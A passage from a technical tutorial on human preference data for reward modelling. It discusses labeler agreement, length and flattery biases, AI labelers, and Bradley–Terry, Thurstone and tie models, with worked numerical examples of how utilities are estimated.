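| InstructGPT | Contractors ranked 4 to 9 responses | About 33,000 training prompts | 72.6% between labelers |
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Workers chose a response at each turn of their own chats | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm | About 63% with researchers |
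| PRISM | Participants scored responses in their own chats | 68,371 scores from 1,500 people | People judged different chats |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 labelers graded each pair | 40,476 pairs | Weighted kappa of 0.89, after filtering |
| Arena | Website visitors voted between two unnamed models | Millions of votes | Usually one vote per pair |

If every pair is equally hard and people make mistakes independently, two people who agree 72.6% of the time must each pick the more popular response about 84% of the time. For 63% agreement, the figure is about 75%. Asking several people helps somewhat. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

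Anthropic's workers chatted with a model and picked one of two responses at each turn to continue with. A typical chat produced about four comparisons. When Bai and colleagues reviewed the workers' contributions, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so much of it reflects the taste of very few people. For the harm data, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, so a developer has to reverse these labels before training. These choices also made each chat more harmful as it continued, which left few examples of a model recovering gracefully. Bai and colleagues thought this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to let workers pick the better response instead.

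*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was designed to show who prefers what. It includes samples chosen to represent the populations of Britain and the United States, covers contested topics, and links every score to a profile of the person who gave it. An analyst has to convert the scores into comparisons, which have the same drawbacks as the scores.

HelpSteer3's 0.89 is a weighted kappa, which measures something different from the other, much lower figures. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect, and the weighted version gives small differences little weight. Two labelers who slightly prefer opposite responses barely lower it. Wang and colleagues also calculated it after keeping only the three judgements of each pair that agreed most, and discarding the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five labelers answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative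 numbers favour the first response. The three closest are 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records a clear win for the second response, with almost perfect agreement, although two of the five labelers clearly preferred the first. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figure partly to this filtering.

Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots, has the least control over its labelers. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". The prompts are fresh and come from people who want an answer. But the site can't train its visitors, and few of them will judge the same pair twice. Some may also recognise a model by its style and vote for a favourite.

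### How collection goes wrong

The average answer in a graded dataset is a quick check for order effects, because it should be near zero if labelers don't favor one side. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average is −0.003 for HelpSteer3 as a whole and −0.128 for its coding questions, a slight lean towards the first response. With 8,857 coding pairs, chance alone would rarely produce a lean larger than about 0.04, so this one is probably real. But labelers may not favor the first position, since better models may have appeared first more often. Repeating pairs with the sides reversed would show which explanation is right.

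A preference for length is hard to separate from a preference for quality, because a longer answer often contains more useful information. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) trained ten models to predict the winners in Anthropic's data. From the text alone, none reached 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding each response's length, toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt raised the best result to 0.84. The features had weak effects individually and mattered more in combination. This suggests that fairly superficial properties help predict what people choose, but it doesn't show that labelers reward length for its own sake.

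A developer can measure how much labelers favor wordiness by padding answer A with two sentences that contain nothing new and asking labelers to compare the two versions. If the padded version wins 60 times in 100, the padding adds about 0.4 to the answer's utility, nearly the whole gap between A and the wordy B. If B's padding added as much, A would beat it only 52% of the time. OpenAI tried to keep labelers from rewarding padding by telling them to mark down long, rambling answers and those that repeated the question. A developer should also watch whether responses grow longer during fine-tuning without becoming more informative.

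Labelers are most tempted to reward flattery when they wrote the prompt themselves, as in Anthropic's data, PRISM and Arena, because the answer can then agree with their own opinions. OpenAI's contractors mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, so they had less reason to favor agreement. In one suggestive case from PRISM, a participant wrote that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the model repeated this as its own view. She scored the response 63 on one occasion and 85 on another. In another case, a participant remarked that someone was clearly "confused and befuddled", and a faulty model repeated the remark word for word. He scored this 91 once and 50 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the 91 to confusion or inattention, but the participant may have read the repetition as agreement.

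To measure the size of the effect, which single cases can't reveal, a developer could collect comparisons of the same two responses under two versions of a prompt in which the user states opposite opinions. Suppose a response wins 60% of the time when the user shares its view and 45% when she doesn't. The utility gap between the two responses then changes by 0.6. Because the bonus for agreeing moves from one response to the other, the change is twice the bonus, so the bonus is 0.3.

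Tired labelers guess more. If a labeler's share of random guesses rises from 10% to 30% during a session, the rate at which she chooses A over D falls from 88% to 80%, but the rate at which she chooses A over B falls only from 61% to 59%, which is too small a change to notice easily. Fatigue is therefore best detected with easy pairs scattered through the session. Other signs are very short answer times and long runs of choices on one side. Giving each labeler the pairs in a different random order keeps fatigue from always affecting the same prompts. Carelessness can affect a lot of the data. The memory study discarded 151 of its 972 original judgements because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour.

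### Whether the labels are preferences at all

All of this assumes that labelers have preferences to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that often they don't, and that developers should find out before deciding how to combine the answers. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, and distinguish four types of response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real view. One PRISM participant scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
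- A constructed preference is a view that someone puts together on the spot. A neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have found it balanced one time and evasive the next.
- A measurement artifact comes from misunderstanding or not reading. A model that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, although it may not be fully settled.

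To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person's answers stay the same over time, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, when the order changes, and across different items that involve the same value. A labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass all of these checks, but their answers will still measure the wrong thing.

Applied to existing data, the tests produce some striking examples but weaker statistics. In PRISM, the researchers found 136 cases in which a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to what the researchers counted as near-duplicates. The prompt and response were both the same in only 65 of these. In the other 71, the person may simply have thought one response was better. The model was also the same in 44 of the 65, and the researchers classified 25 of these exact repeats as non-attitudes, partly by judging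 whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. By that criterion, inconsistent scores for greetings count as non-attitudes almost automatically.

The best-known result uses *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five people and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent people flipped this verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, however, using only the more consistent half of the people flipped 17 verdicts, or 11.3% of the 150, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% may have come from adding the two.

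Either figure would probably be lower for ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues chose borderline cases, with 84% of their prompts from the middle of the intended range of harm, where a small change can flip the verdict. The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts, instead of using repeated items. Someone who gives a question about preventing self-harm 10 and a request for methods 90 will look inconsistent, although the distinction is sensible. Some of the "consistent" people may have treated everything on a sensitive theme as harmful, which might help explain why that group's scores were 13 points higher on average.

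These are all scores, and only part of the finding applies to comparisons. Day-to-day changes in a labeler's strictness shift her scores but cancel when she compares two responses, and a comparison has no threshold at 50. If she has no view about greetings, she chooses between two of them at random, which the basic model already represents as a gap of zero. Such labels waste money but don't mislead unless something irrelevant, like position or length, influences the choice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task than stating an abstract preference, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

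Constructed preferences are a bigger problem, because a change in what the labeler values does not cancel out. To test how stable real comparisons are, the memory study had ten people judge 75 of their earlier pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". If all pairs were equally hard, 68% would mean that each answer matched the person's usual preference about 80% of the time. The true figure may be a little higher, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. The noise model predicts the difference between strong and slight preferences, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance.

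The wider concern therefore holds for comparisons, but the 18.6% figure should not be applied to them. No one in this debate has shown that removing inconsistent labelers gives a better reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave that question open.

### AI labelers

A developer can replace the labeler with a language model by putting the instructions, the prompt and both responses into one text. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which the model reads a question from the forum Reddit and two answers, and must predict which answer readers would upvote. This is a different task from judging the answers' quality. The instructions end with "Output 1 or 2 to indicate the winning answer."

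The developer can also read off the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2" instead of taking a single answer. If A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the model is biased towards whichever response comes first, and the average of 0.6 is a fairer estimate. Running every comparison in both orders doubles the number of queries, but it is much easier with a model than with people, who would remember the pair.

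*TaP* (2025) compared the judgments of people and several models on 300 pairs, with ties allowed. The models agreed with people between about 80% and 90.33% of the time. They agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which was more often than people agreed with each other. But agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

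How closely AI labelers agree with people also depends on the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had classified texts, for instance by whether they contained negative campaigning. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the seven clearer tasks, agreement between people averaged 0.61, and all but one of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. On the seven less clear tasks, agreement between people averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with people. Classifying texts isn't the same as choosing between responses, but the pattern suggests that an AI labeler adds the least certainty on tasks where people already disagree.

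AI labelers have biases of their own. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to answer in a similar way, and that the order of the responses sways AI judges more than it did the human labelers in their study. Models can also use a scale very differently from people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that people gave 88% of a set of summaries the top score for fluency, while Gemini-Flash gave it to 1%, or 68% after seeing four examples. Comparing summaries instead of scoring them would remove the effect of a uniformly harsh standard, but not of a preference for one style over another.

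In the memory study, the right answer depended on the individual. Given the query, both responses and the notes about the user, an AI judge correctly predicted which response that user had called much better 59.6% of the time, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice. The automatic judges picked the personalised response far more often than the users did. When the researchers told the answering models to use personal details as much as possible, users preferred the answer without them in 49.3% of cases and the personalised one in 34.6%. A developer who relied on the AI labels would have trained the model to do more of what these users disliked.

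## Choosing a model of the noise

The running example has so far used logistic noise without justification. The noise distribution determines the curve that turns a utility gap into a choice probability. For choices between two responses, the two standard curves barely differ. The choice of model matters more when labelers can declare ties, when some labelers are more careful than others, or when labelers rank several responses at once.

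### Two models from one picture

Suppose the labeler's impression of each response is its utility plus a random perturbation, and she picks the response with the higher impression. If A has utility 1.0 and B has utility 0.5, her impressions might be 0.8 for A and 1.1 for B, so she would pick B. The noise in the earlier sections is the difference between the two perturbations.

If each perturbation is normal with standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent ones is also normal, with standard deviation 1.414σ. This gives Thurstone's model:

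P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) ÷ 1.414σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the normal bell curve that lies below z.

The Bradley–Terry model follows if the perturbations have a Gumbel distribution instead. This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, in which a perturbation falls below z with probability exp(−exp(−z ÷ s)). The easiest way to get from there to the formula is to turn each impression into a waiting time, exp(−impression ÷ s). A higher impression gives a shorter time, so the labeler picks the response whose alarm rings first. With Gumbel perturbations, each alarm is equally likely to ring at any moment, like a radioactive atom decaying, and its rate is exp(u ÷ s). A's rate is 2.72 and B's is 1.65. When two such alarms compete, each rings first in proportion to its rate:

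P(A over B) = 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1.65) = 0.622

The rates are the strengths that Zermelo gave his chess players. Dividing the top and bottom by A's rate gives the usual form of the model:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) ÷ s))

The table gives the result for all six pairs. For Thurstone's model, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.70, the value that brings the two curves closest together.

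| Pair | Utility gap | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| A over C | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.811 |
| B over D | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| A over D | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.929 |

The curves never differ by more than one percentage point. An analyst who knew the true utilities would still need about 9,000 labels on the pair A and C to reliably tell a probability of 0.731 from one of 0.722.

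The models differ at very wide gaps. At a gap of 8, the worse response wins about once in 3,000 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 770,000 under Thurstone, so one careless click on an easy pair distorts a Thurstone fit more than a Bradley–Terry fit. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the preference for Bradley–Terry's logistic curve to a better fit in practice and easier mathematics.

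The randomness can come from two places. Either a labeler's impressions fluctuate from one comparison to the next, or each labeler has fixed impressions and the randomness lies in who happens to get the pair. With one label per pair, both explanations predict the same data. Their predictions differ when one person judges all three pairs among A, B and C. Her answers never form a cycle if her impressions are fixed, but they do about 21% of the time if she forms new impressions for every comparison. Paying to ask the same person again is useful only if her impressions fluctuate.

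Both models assume the same amount of noise for every response. Thurstone's general law allows the amount to vary, which is useful because a joke, for instance, may well divide readers more than a definition does. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise shows that a broader family of probabilistic reward models reduces to Bradley–Terry only under particular assumptions about the distributions.

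### Where the unit of utility comes from

Both formulas depend only on the utility gap divided by the noise scale s, so the zero point is arbitrary and the noise scale sets the unit of utility. With s fixed at 1, each unit of the gap multiplies the odds by 2.72, so a gap of 2.0 means odds of 7.39 to 1.

This makes it risky to compare utilities from separate fits. Suppose a second, more careful team has the same utilities as the first but a noise scale of 0.5. It prefers A to B 73% of the time, so an analyst who sets s to 1 for both teams will estimate a utility gap of 1.0 for the second team and 0.5 for the first. The second team seems to care twice as much about the difference, when it is only more consistent. The analyst can estimate the ratio of the two noise scales by fitting both teams together, but only if she assumes they have the same utilities. Likewise, a reward model's outputs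 may be more spread out only because its training labels were more consistent.

### Ties and degrees of preference

Neither standard model allows ties. In the formulas below, d is the utility gap divided by s, and logistic(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)).

In 1967 Rao and Kupper suggested that a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small for her to perceive. If her threshold is t, then

- P(A wins) = logistic(d − t)
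- P(B wins) = logistic(−d − t)
- P(tie) = whatever remains

Davidson's model of 1970 starts from Luce's choice axiom, so offering a tie must not change the odds between A and B. It gives each outcome a weight and divides by the total:

- A wins: exp(u(A) ÷ s)
- B wins: exp(u(B) ÷ s)
- tie: 2ν × the square root of the product of the two weights above

where ν controls how common ties are. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends this version to choices among more than two items.

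Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set both models so that two equally good responses tie half the time, which means t = 1.10 and ν = 1. With these values the running example gives:

| Pair and model | A wins | Tie | A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, Rao–Kupper | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| A and B, Davidson | 32% | 49% | 19% |
| A and D, Rao–Kupper | 80% | 17% | 3% |
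| A and D, Davidson | 60% | 35% | 5% |

The models predict nearly the same rate of ties for the close pair but different rates for the easy one, so an analyst can choose between them by counting how often labelers declare ties on easy pairs. The choice also determines whether dropping ties distorts the estimated gap. Under Davidson's model, A wins 62% of the decisive comparisons with B, the same share as if ties had not been allowed. Under Rao and Kupper's model, A wins 68%, and an analyst who dropped the ties would estimate a gap of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

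Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Treating the tied pairs as ordinary wins made the fine-tuned models worse. With either tie model, performance was about as good as with clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. The Rao–Kupper version also learned to distinguish new clear pairs from new tied ones with 73% accuracy, compared with 60% after ordinary training on clear pairs and 50% for guessing. This is a reason to keep ties that have already been collected, although no labeler declared these ties and including them did not improve the translations.

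Graded answers need only more thresholds:

P(A is better by at least grade k) = logistic(d − t(k))

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "slightly better", 1 for "better" and 2.5 for "much better". Labelers then prefer A to B 62% of the time, call it at least "better" 38% of the time, and call it "much better" 12% of the time. This approach improves on fixed weights, such as counting "much better" triple, because the analyst estimates the thresholds from the data. She can also estimate them separately for each team, which would help with HelpSteer3, where the two labeling companies may have used the grades differently. Another option is to require a larger gap during training when the stated preference is stronger. Chen and colleagues note that this offset works much like Rao and Kupper's threshold.

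### Careless and unreliable labelers

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers has a simple formula. If a share ε of answers is random, then

P(A over B) = ε ÷ 2 + (1 − ε) × logistic(d)

When ε is 10%, every label has a probability of at least 5%, so a single wrong click on an easy pair can't move the estimates very far. However, close pairs provide almost no information about ε. At this ε, labelers choose A over B 61% of the time and A over C 71% of the time, but a plain Bradley–Terry model with every gap reduced by 11% predicts the same percentages. Distinguishing carelessness from small differences in quality requires easy pairs, such as A and D.

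People also differ in how careless they are. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, therefore gave each labeler k her own reliability η(k), between 0 and 1:

P(k prefers A to B) = η(k) × logistic(d) + (1 − η(k)) × logistic(−d)

A labeler with a reliability of 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, and one with a reliability of 0.5 guesses at random. A labeler below 0.5 tends to pick the worse response, perhaps because she misread the instructions, and the analyst can reverse her labels instead of discarding them. If every labeler answers at random 10% of the time, they all have a reliability of 0.95. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), the plain Bradley–Terry model does badly when reliability varies among crowd workers.

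The extra parameters introduce another ambiguity. Reversing the sign of every utility and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves all the predictions unchanged. The analyst has to assume that most labelers do better than chance to rule out the reversed ranking, in which D is the best answer and nearly every labeler usually picks the worse answer in a pair.

Another version gives each labeler a personal precision γ(k), making the probability logistic(γ(k) × d). *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that a labeler with a very small γ gives nearly random labels, which then have little influence on the estimates. A low γ describes a labeler who is less discerning, while a low η describes one who is inattentive. For example, a labeler with a precision of 0.5 and one with a reliability of 0.75 both pick A over B 56% of the time, but the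 first picks A over D 78% of the time and the second only 71%, because inattention causes errors even on easy pairs like this one.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reviews other models that also estimate systematic biases. For example, a constant added to d whenever A is on the left could represent a labeler's preference for the left-hand response. Estimates of reliability may be too low for labelers with unusual but sincere tastes, because their answers look much like those of unreliable labelers.

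### Rankings

The picture of competing alarms extends directly to rankings. The labeler puts the responses in the order in which their alarms ring, so each place goes to one of the remaining responses in proportion to its rate. This is the Plackett–Luce model. The rates of A, B, C and D are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.22, which add up to 5.59. The probability of the correct ranking is therefore

(2.72 ÷ 5.59) × (1.65 ÷ 2.87) × (1 ÷ 1.22) = 0.23

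so labelers would rank all four responses correctly in less than a quarter of cases. With normal perturbations there is no such simple product, and the analyst has to approximate an integral, which is a practical reason to prefer Gumbel noise.

Developers often split a ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry model to each, but pairs from one ranking aren't independent. Multiplying the six pair probabilities gives 0.19 instead of 0.23, because treating the pairs as independent assigns some probability to cyclic answers, which a ranking can't contain. *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020) treats splitting as equivalent to modeling the whole ranking if the pairs are independent, and notes that splitting also allows the use of partial rankings.

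### How the data can contradict the model

Four responses have six pair probabilities but only three independent utility gaps, so the data may not fit the model. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Both of those are 1.65 to 1, so the odds of A over C must be 1.65 × 1.65 = 2.72 to 1.

Other noise curves lead to weaker requirements, known as stochastic transitivity. Suppose labelers prefer response A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to prefer A to C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires them to prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B, and at least as often as they prefer B to C. Any model, including Thurstone's, satisfies both requirements if the probability of preferring the higher-utility response rises with the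 utility gap.

It isn't hard to think of responses that would break the strong version. Let F be a copy of A with one typo corrected, and suppose labelers choose as follows:

- F over A: 95%
- A over B: 62%
- F over B: 64%

Under the strong rule, labelers should prefer F to B at least 95% of the time, and under the Bradley–Terry rule, 97% of the time. The first two figures imply a gap in utility of 3.4 between F and B, while the third implies 0.6, so no set of utilities fits all three. This happens because F and A are nearly identical. The labeler's opinion of the explanation affects both copies equally and cancels, so only the typo separates them. The perturbations for the two copies are therefore not independent, although the standard derivation assumes they are. This makes lightly edited responses useful for measuring the effect of a feature but risky to mix with ordinary pairs. The weak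 rule still holds here, so the order F, A, B remains meaningful. If labelers instead preferred F to A 70% of the time, A to B 70% and B to F 60%, the weak rule would also fail and no order would fit.

Near-copies also break Luce's assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on the others. Labelers offered only A and B pick B 38% of the time. If F, a near-copy of A with roughly the same utility, is added, the model predicts that B's share will fall to 23%. But someone who preferred B to A would probably still prefer it to two copies of A, so B might keep most of its 38%. This is a problem for rankings and for choices among several responses, but not for plain comparisons, which never include a third option.

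To test transitivity, a developer needs many labels on all three pairs from a set of three responses. With 100 labels per pair, a 60% preference for one response is just far enough from 50% to be convincing. Most training data can't be used this way because each response appears in only one comparison. Arena's data are better suited, although they compare whole models rather than single responses. The version that Sun, Shen and Ton cite has 1.7 million votes on 130 models, so each model appears in more than 26,000 votes on average.

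### When only the order matters

Picking the best of several responses requires knowing only their order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) therefore argue, in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, that the Bradley–Terry model does more than necessary by trying to predict how often each response wins. They assume only that labelers are right at least half the time, and more often when the two responses differ more in utility. They count an estimate as successful if it ranks responses in the same order as the true utilities, even if it gets the differences between them wrong.

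Their alternative treats each comparison as two separate examples. The preferred response gets the label "win" and the other gets "loss", and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from one response at a time. The log odds of winning then serve as the estimated utility. If every response in the running example meets the other three equally often, the results are:

| Response | True utility | Share of comparisons won | Log odds |
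|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 76% | 1.15 |
| B | 0.5 | 63% | 0.52 |
| C | 0 | 49% | −0.05 |
| D | −1.5 | 13% | −1.94 |

The order is correct, but the gaps are somewhat too wide. The correct order also depends on fair pairing. Suppose A had been compared only with B, while nine in ten of B's comparisons had been with D and the rest with A. A would have won 62% of its comparisons and B 83%, so the classifier would have ranked B first. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this mistake because it takes the opponent into account.

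Sun and colleagues also prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the labels must mostly agree with the true order, but the guarantee is weak at realistic noise levels. In one case that satisfies their conditions, the model agrees with 99.5% of the labels, and the labels are at least 97% reliable on nearly all pairs. The theorem then guarantees only that the model gets the order right just under 70% of the time. Support for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

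The experiments covered more than 12,000 runs. The researchers generated responses to the prompts in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data with three open models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning. They produced the labels with an existing reward model, which they treated as the truth, and added noise. They then trained Bradley–Terry networks and two kinds of classifier, neural networks and sets of decision trees, on up to 40,000 comparisons. Each trained model picked the best of 500 responses to each new prompt, and the original reward model scored its choices.

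The classifiers generally chose better responses than the Bradley–Terry models at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. When Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less as the noise grew. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are probably noisier than that, which favours the classifiers.

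However, the simulated labels had logistic noise, so Bradley–Terry did worse than the classifier even though its assumption was true. The experiments therefore suggest that the classifier was easier to train on noisy data, not that the Bradley–Terry assumption made the results worse. The researchers also drew both responses in a pair from the same model, so no response was systematically compared with weaker ones. In a dataset like HelpSteer3, which pairs responses from different models, the classifier could overrate a response because it was compared with weak ones. Knowing the order of the utilities is also not always enough. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty weighs each improvement in utility against the increase in KL divergence, so the size of the gaps matters.

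Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than the usual same-prompt comparisons. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, as they often are when one model writes both. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so fewer labels are wrong. Such comparisons would also put answers about the sky and answers about tax law on one scale, which same-prompt comparisons cannot do. But the labels were simulated using a known score for every response. A person may not know whether a good explanation of the sky is better than a fair answer about tax, and her labels could be noisy enough to cancel the benefit.

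## Estimating the utilities and checking the estimate

The running example started from known utilities. In practice an analyst has only the labels and must estimate the utilities that best explain them. The easiest case is a short list of items that labelers compare many times. Suppose labelers compare three items, P, Q and R, ten times per pair. P beats Q 7–3, P beats R 8–2, and Q beats R 6–4.

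### Fitting a fixed list of items

The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the utilities that make the observed labels most probable. Under the Bradley–Terry model with the noise scale set to 1, each label has a probability of logistic(u(winner) − u(loser)). Multiplying 30 such probabilities gives a tiny number, so analysts add their logarithms instead:

log-likelihood = sum over all comparisons of log logistic(u(winner) − u(loser))

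If all three utilities are equal, each label has a probability of 0.5 and the sum is 30 × log 0.5 = −20.8. Utilities of 1.33 for P, 0.44 for Q and 0 for R raise the sum to −17.8, which is the maximum. The only other sets that reach this maximum add the same constant to all three of these utilities.

A computer can find these values by starting anywhere and moving uphill, because the log-likelihood is concave. It never curves upwards, so it has no lower peak where the search might get stuck. Each comparison contributes log logistic(gap), which rises steeply while the gap is negative and levels off once it is positive. The curvature of this term is −p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the label, so it is never positive. The log-likelihood is the sum of these concave terms, so it is concave too.

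At the peak of the log-likelihood, each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. Raising P's utility slightly increases the log-likelihood of each comparison P won, in proportion to the predicted chance that P would lose, and decreases that of each comparison P lost, in proportion to the predicted chance that P would win. The total change is proportional to P's actual wins minus its expected wins. If this difference were not zero, raising or lowering P's utility would improve the fit, so it must be zero at the peak.

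| Item | Expected wins | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|
| P | 7.09 against Q + 7.91 against R = 15 | 7 + 8 = 15 |
| Q | 2.91 against P + 6.09 against R = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| R | 2.09 against P + 3.91 against Q = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

A simple algorithm that Ford published in 1957 uses this condition directly. It works with strengths, which are the exponentials of the utilities, and repeatedly replaces each one with

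strength = actual wins ÷ sum over the item's comparisons of 1 ÷ (own strength + opponent's strength)

If all strengths start at 1, the first round changes P's to 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5, Q's to 0.9 and R's to 0.6. P's utility relative to R's is 0.92 after one round, 1.16 after two and 1.25 after three, and it converges to 1.33. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes the method as slow but reliable and easy to program.

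When comparisons arrive one at a time, as in chess, it takes less computation to adjust only the utilities of the two items involved. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, explains that Elo's chess ratings are updated this way, with one small gradient ascent step after each game. With a step size of 0.1, an expected win by P over R moves each utility by 0.02, while an upset by R moves each by 0.08.

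The estimates depend only on each item's total wins, so they can hide a bad fit. Suppose P had beaten Q 9–1 but R only 6–4, and Q had beaten R 8–2. The totals would still be 15, 9 and 6, and the utilities would be unchanged. But the model predicts that P would beat Q about seven times and R about eight times, and a mismatch this large would occur by chance only about 2 times in 100. An analyst should therefore compare expected and actual wins for each pair as well as for each item. The estimates are also very uncertain with only thirty labels. The gap between Q and R is 0.44, give or take about 0.55, so it isn't clear that Q is better.

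### When there is no finite answer

Suppose P had won all 20 of its comparisons. Setting P's utility 5 above the others gives those 20 wins a combined probability of 87%, and setting it 10 above gives 99.9%. Raising it further always increases the probability slightly, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

The same thing can happen to a whole group of items. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. Ford proved that finite estimates exist only if one can travel along the arrows from any item to any other. Butler and Whelan use these routes to sort out what the data can say about each pair:

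- If routes run both ways, the estimated probability of a win lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a route runs only from the first item to the second, the model predicts that the first always wins.
- If there is no route either way, any probability fits the data equally well.

The last case arises when the comparison graph, the network of items and compared pairs, falls into separate pieces. If labelers compare P only with Q, and R only with S, nothing in the data relates P to R. If the algorithm reaches its limit on rounds without settling, the estimates may be infinite. A disconnected graph may not produce this warning, because the algorithm can settle on one of many equally good solutions. An analyst should therefore check the graph directly.

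The usual repair subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood:

(λ ÷ 2) × sum of the squared utilities

This has the same effect as assuming, before seeing any labels, that the utilities follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 1 ÷ λ. Such an assumption is called a prior. When one item beats another 10–0, a λ of 1 gives a gap of 2.1 and a predicted win rate of 89%, while a λ of 0.1 gives 3.9 and 98%. In the worked case, a λ of 1 shrinks the utilities of P and Q, relative to R, from 1.33 and 0.44 to 1.13 and 0.38. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) adjusts the win counts instead. For example, adding half a win to each side turns 10–0 into 10.5–0.5 and gives a gap of 3.0.

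These repairs give quite different answers for the same clean sweep, so in choosing one the analyst decides how convincing ten wins in a row should be. She can make that choice less arbitrary by setting aside some comparisons and picking the λ that predicts them best. A penalty can't fix a disconnected graph in the same way. It centres each piece on zero, so any ranking of P against R comes from the assumption that the two pieces are equally good on average.

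Language model data have both problems in an extreme form. No comparison links responses to different prompts, so each prompt forms a separate piece. Most responses also appear in only one comparison, so nearly every response is either undefeated or winless. Fitting a separate utility to each response would be pointless and would give no estimate for responses the policy has yet to write, so the estimate has to use what responses have in common.

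### Utilities for unseen responses

The simplest way to estimate utilities is to describe each response by a few features and assume that its utility is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the features are whether the answer is correct (1 or 0) and how many sentences of padding it contains, with weights of 2.0 and −0.25. If answers A and B are both correct, but A has no padding and B has two sentences, the utility gap is 0.5. A new correct answer with four sentences of padding has a utility 1.0 below A's, so the model predicts that labelers will prefer A 73% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

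The prediction depends only on the first response's features minus the second's, so we can fit the weights by running ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, on these differences. If both responses in every pair contain the same amount of padding, the difference in padding is always zero and we can't estimate padding's weight from the data.

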